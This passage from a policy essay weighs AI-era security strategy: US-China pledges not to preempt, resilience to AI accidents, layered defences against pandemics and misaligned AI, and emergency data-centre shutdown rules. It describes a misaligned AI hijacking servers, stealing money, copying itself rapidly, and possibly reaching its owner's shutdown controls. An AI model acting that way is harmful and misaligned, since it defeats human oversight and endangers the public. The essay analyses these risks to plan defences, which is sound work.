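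Michael Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he combines the pledge with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and a national resilience programme. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a superpower would sabotage a rival's project before letting it win, a government would be most likely to break its pledge when it most feared that its rival would win.

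Resilience may even help a country that loses the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent AI accidents as companies connect unpredictable systems to complicated infrastructure. The country that gains most from AI may be the one that loses least to accidents. Suppose the first country to adopt advanced AI gains $100 billion a year from it but loses $40 billion a year to accidents. A second country starts two years later and gains the same amount each year, but loses only $20 billion because it is better prepared. Eight years after the first country started, both have a net gain of $480 billion, and from then on the second is ahead.

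The accident costs that Jackson cites range from millions to billions of dollars, and he places even the largest well below a national catastrophe. A country can absorb losses on that scale and learn from them.

### Harms that nobody can repair

Some harms give people no chance to learn. In the blackout example, ten successful attacks a year are bad but tolerable, because power is restored after each one. If a single successful attack killed everyone, remedy would be useless, and avoidance and defence would have to work every time.

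Suppose 50 groups a year each attempt one attack, or 500 attempts in ten years. Defenders have three independent layers of protection, and each layer stops 90 per cent of the attempts that reach it. One attempt in 1,000 then succeeds. If each success causes $10 billion of damage, the expected loss over the decade is $5 billion, which a large country can easily bear. If a single success would cause extinction, the chance of extinction within the decade is 39 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, defenders could let through no more than about one attempt in 50,000.

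*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends layers of this kind, which it calls a "Swiss cheese" defence because each layer covers holes in the others. But it finds the balance between attack and defence uncertain, and concludes that humanity might face an existential threat even after developers solve alignment. The layers also may not fail independently, because an intelligent attacker, unlike an accident, looks for a way through all of them.

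An engineered pandemic falls between a blackout and extinction. The deaths can't be undone, but a disease takes time to spread. If infections double every five days, detecting the outbreak 30 days sooner means responding when there are a sixty-fourth as many cases. Vaccines and protective equipment can then save most people. An attacker who released several diseases in many cities at once would leave much less time. In Yudkowsky's scenario, microscopic machines kill everyone simultaneously, so there is no time to respond once the harm begins.

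Critics of preemption generally see this limit. Fearon writes that if AGI let people everywhere make and release deadly, infectious pathogens, more than one of the world's eight billion people would certainly try. He hopes AGI would be equally good at designing vaccines, but he wants states to consider controls too, because they share an interest in preventing such attacks. He expects those controls to be much harder to enforce than nuclear ones, since biology has many beneficial uses.

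### Defending every front

Attackers can also choose where to strike, which is the main reason Tyre gives in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* for expecting defence to fail. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* defines the balance in a conflict as the ratio of the cost of an attack to the cost of protecting against it. If an attack costs $3 million and protection costs $1 million, the defender has a threefold advantage when there is only one target. But if the attacker can choose among ten equally valuable targets, the defender has to spend $10 million to protect them all.

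Defenders usually have far more money, though. With 100 times the attacker's budget, a defender could protect 300 such targets. Governments and large companies can outspend a terrorist group by much more than that. But defenders can't spend money protecting a target they haven't thought of, and a system much more intelligent than they are might find many of these.

The attacker has weak points too. Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone who wants to use a biological weapon needs materials, special equipment and practical skill, and that AI supplies only part of this. If an attack has six steps and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one, it succeeds 26 per cent of the time. If the government cuts the attacker's chance at just one step to 10 per cent, the attack succeeds only 3 per cent of the time. DNA screening is meant to make one step harder in this way, but it will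 fail if AI shows attackers how to avoid that step.

Defenders can also take some encouragement from history, because decisive offensive weapons have been rare, as one of Tyre's readers pointed out. Nuclear weapons come closest, and so far they have deterred great powers from attacking each other. Fearon even guesses that AI will favour the defender in conventional war, because an advancing army has to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire.

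This evidence is reassuring about armies but much less reassuring about pathogens or misaligned AI systems. The threat of retaliation does not deter a person who wants to die, and may not deter an AI system that has no population or territory to protect. The historical record also covers a limited number of inventions. If AI compressed a century of research into ten years, weapons that used to appear once a century would appear about once a decade.

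*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that, as a rough rule, an aligned system defending against a misaligned superintelligence would need broadly the same capabilities as its opponent. If so, people would have to build an equally dangerous system and be sure that it was aligned, because backup generators and software updates would not protect them.

None of this shows that preemption would do better. An enforcer facing thirty builders would still very likely miss at least one. The limits of resilience are a strong reason to act while there are few builders, but they don't make force effective after the ability to build has spread.

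### Coercion that remains possible

A government that gave up attacking training projects could still use coercion in other ways. It could prosecute people who use AI to do harm, which Bernardi and colleagues count as a form of avoidance because the threat of punishment discourages others. It could also impose legal duties on the companies that supply what an attacker needs, for example by fining sellers of synthetic DNA that do not screen their orders. Inspectors can find these companies even though nobody can find every copy of an open-weight model.

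Giving up on preemption would not require giving up controls at the frontier. Toner thinks that chip controls are useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement, but that they could still limit how many actors build the enormous clusters that frontier training now requires. She is also open to using chips with built-in restrictions to verify agreements between the United States and China.

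Once a misaligned system has hijacked servers or stolen money, the government can act on evidence, rather than on a forecast as it would with a training project. Cloud companies can close the system's accounts, police can seize machines, and network operators can cut its connections. They need to act quickly, because a system that doubled its number of copies every day would go from one copy to about 1,000 during ten days of official debate.

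Officials can rehearse such decisions. Predd and colleagues describe four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Governments can also agree in advance on rules for emergency shutdowns, including who may order a data centre shut down, what evidence they need, and when the owner may restart it. If a legislature had approved these rules, using them would not bypass normal lawmaking. The rules would work best for systems that need large data centres, and would do little about a copy on a private server.

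The hardest case for any promise not to preempt is a misaligned system running in another country. If the pledge Mazarr proposes forbade all interference, China might have to wait while an American company failed to control its own model. If it allowed interference whenever a system seemed misaligned, either government could claim misalignment as a pretext to sabotage a successful rival. The two governments would need to agree on what evidence justifies outside help and how to ask for it quickly. They could send the request through the incident channel they announced in September 2026.

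The measures that protect an AI industry from attack could also make an emergency shutdown harder. Spare data centres and backup power keep a company's systems running after an enemy strike, but they could also keep a misaligned system running when its owner is trying to stop it. A company that follows RAND's advice would therefore need a way to shut down all its sites at once, and would have to keep that control out of reach of foreign hackers and its own AI.
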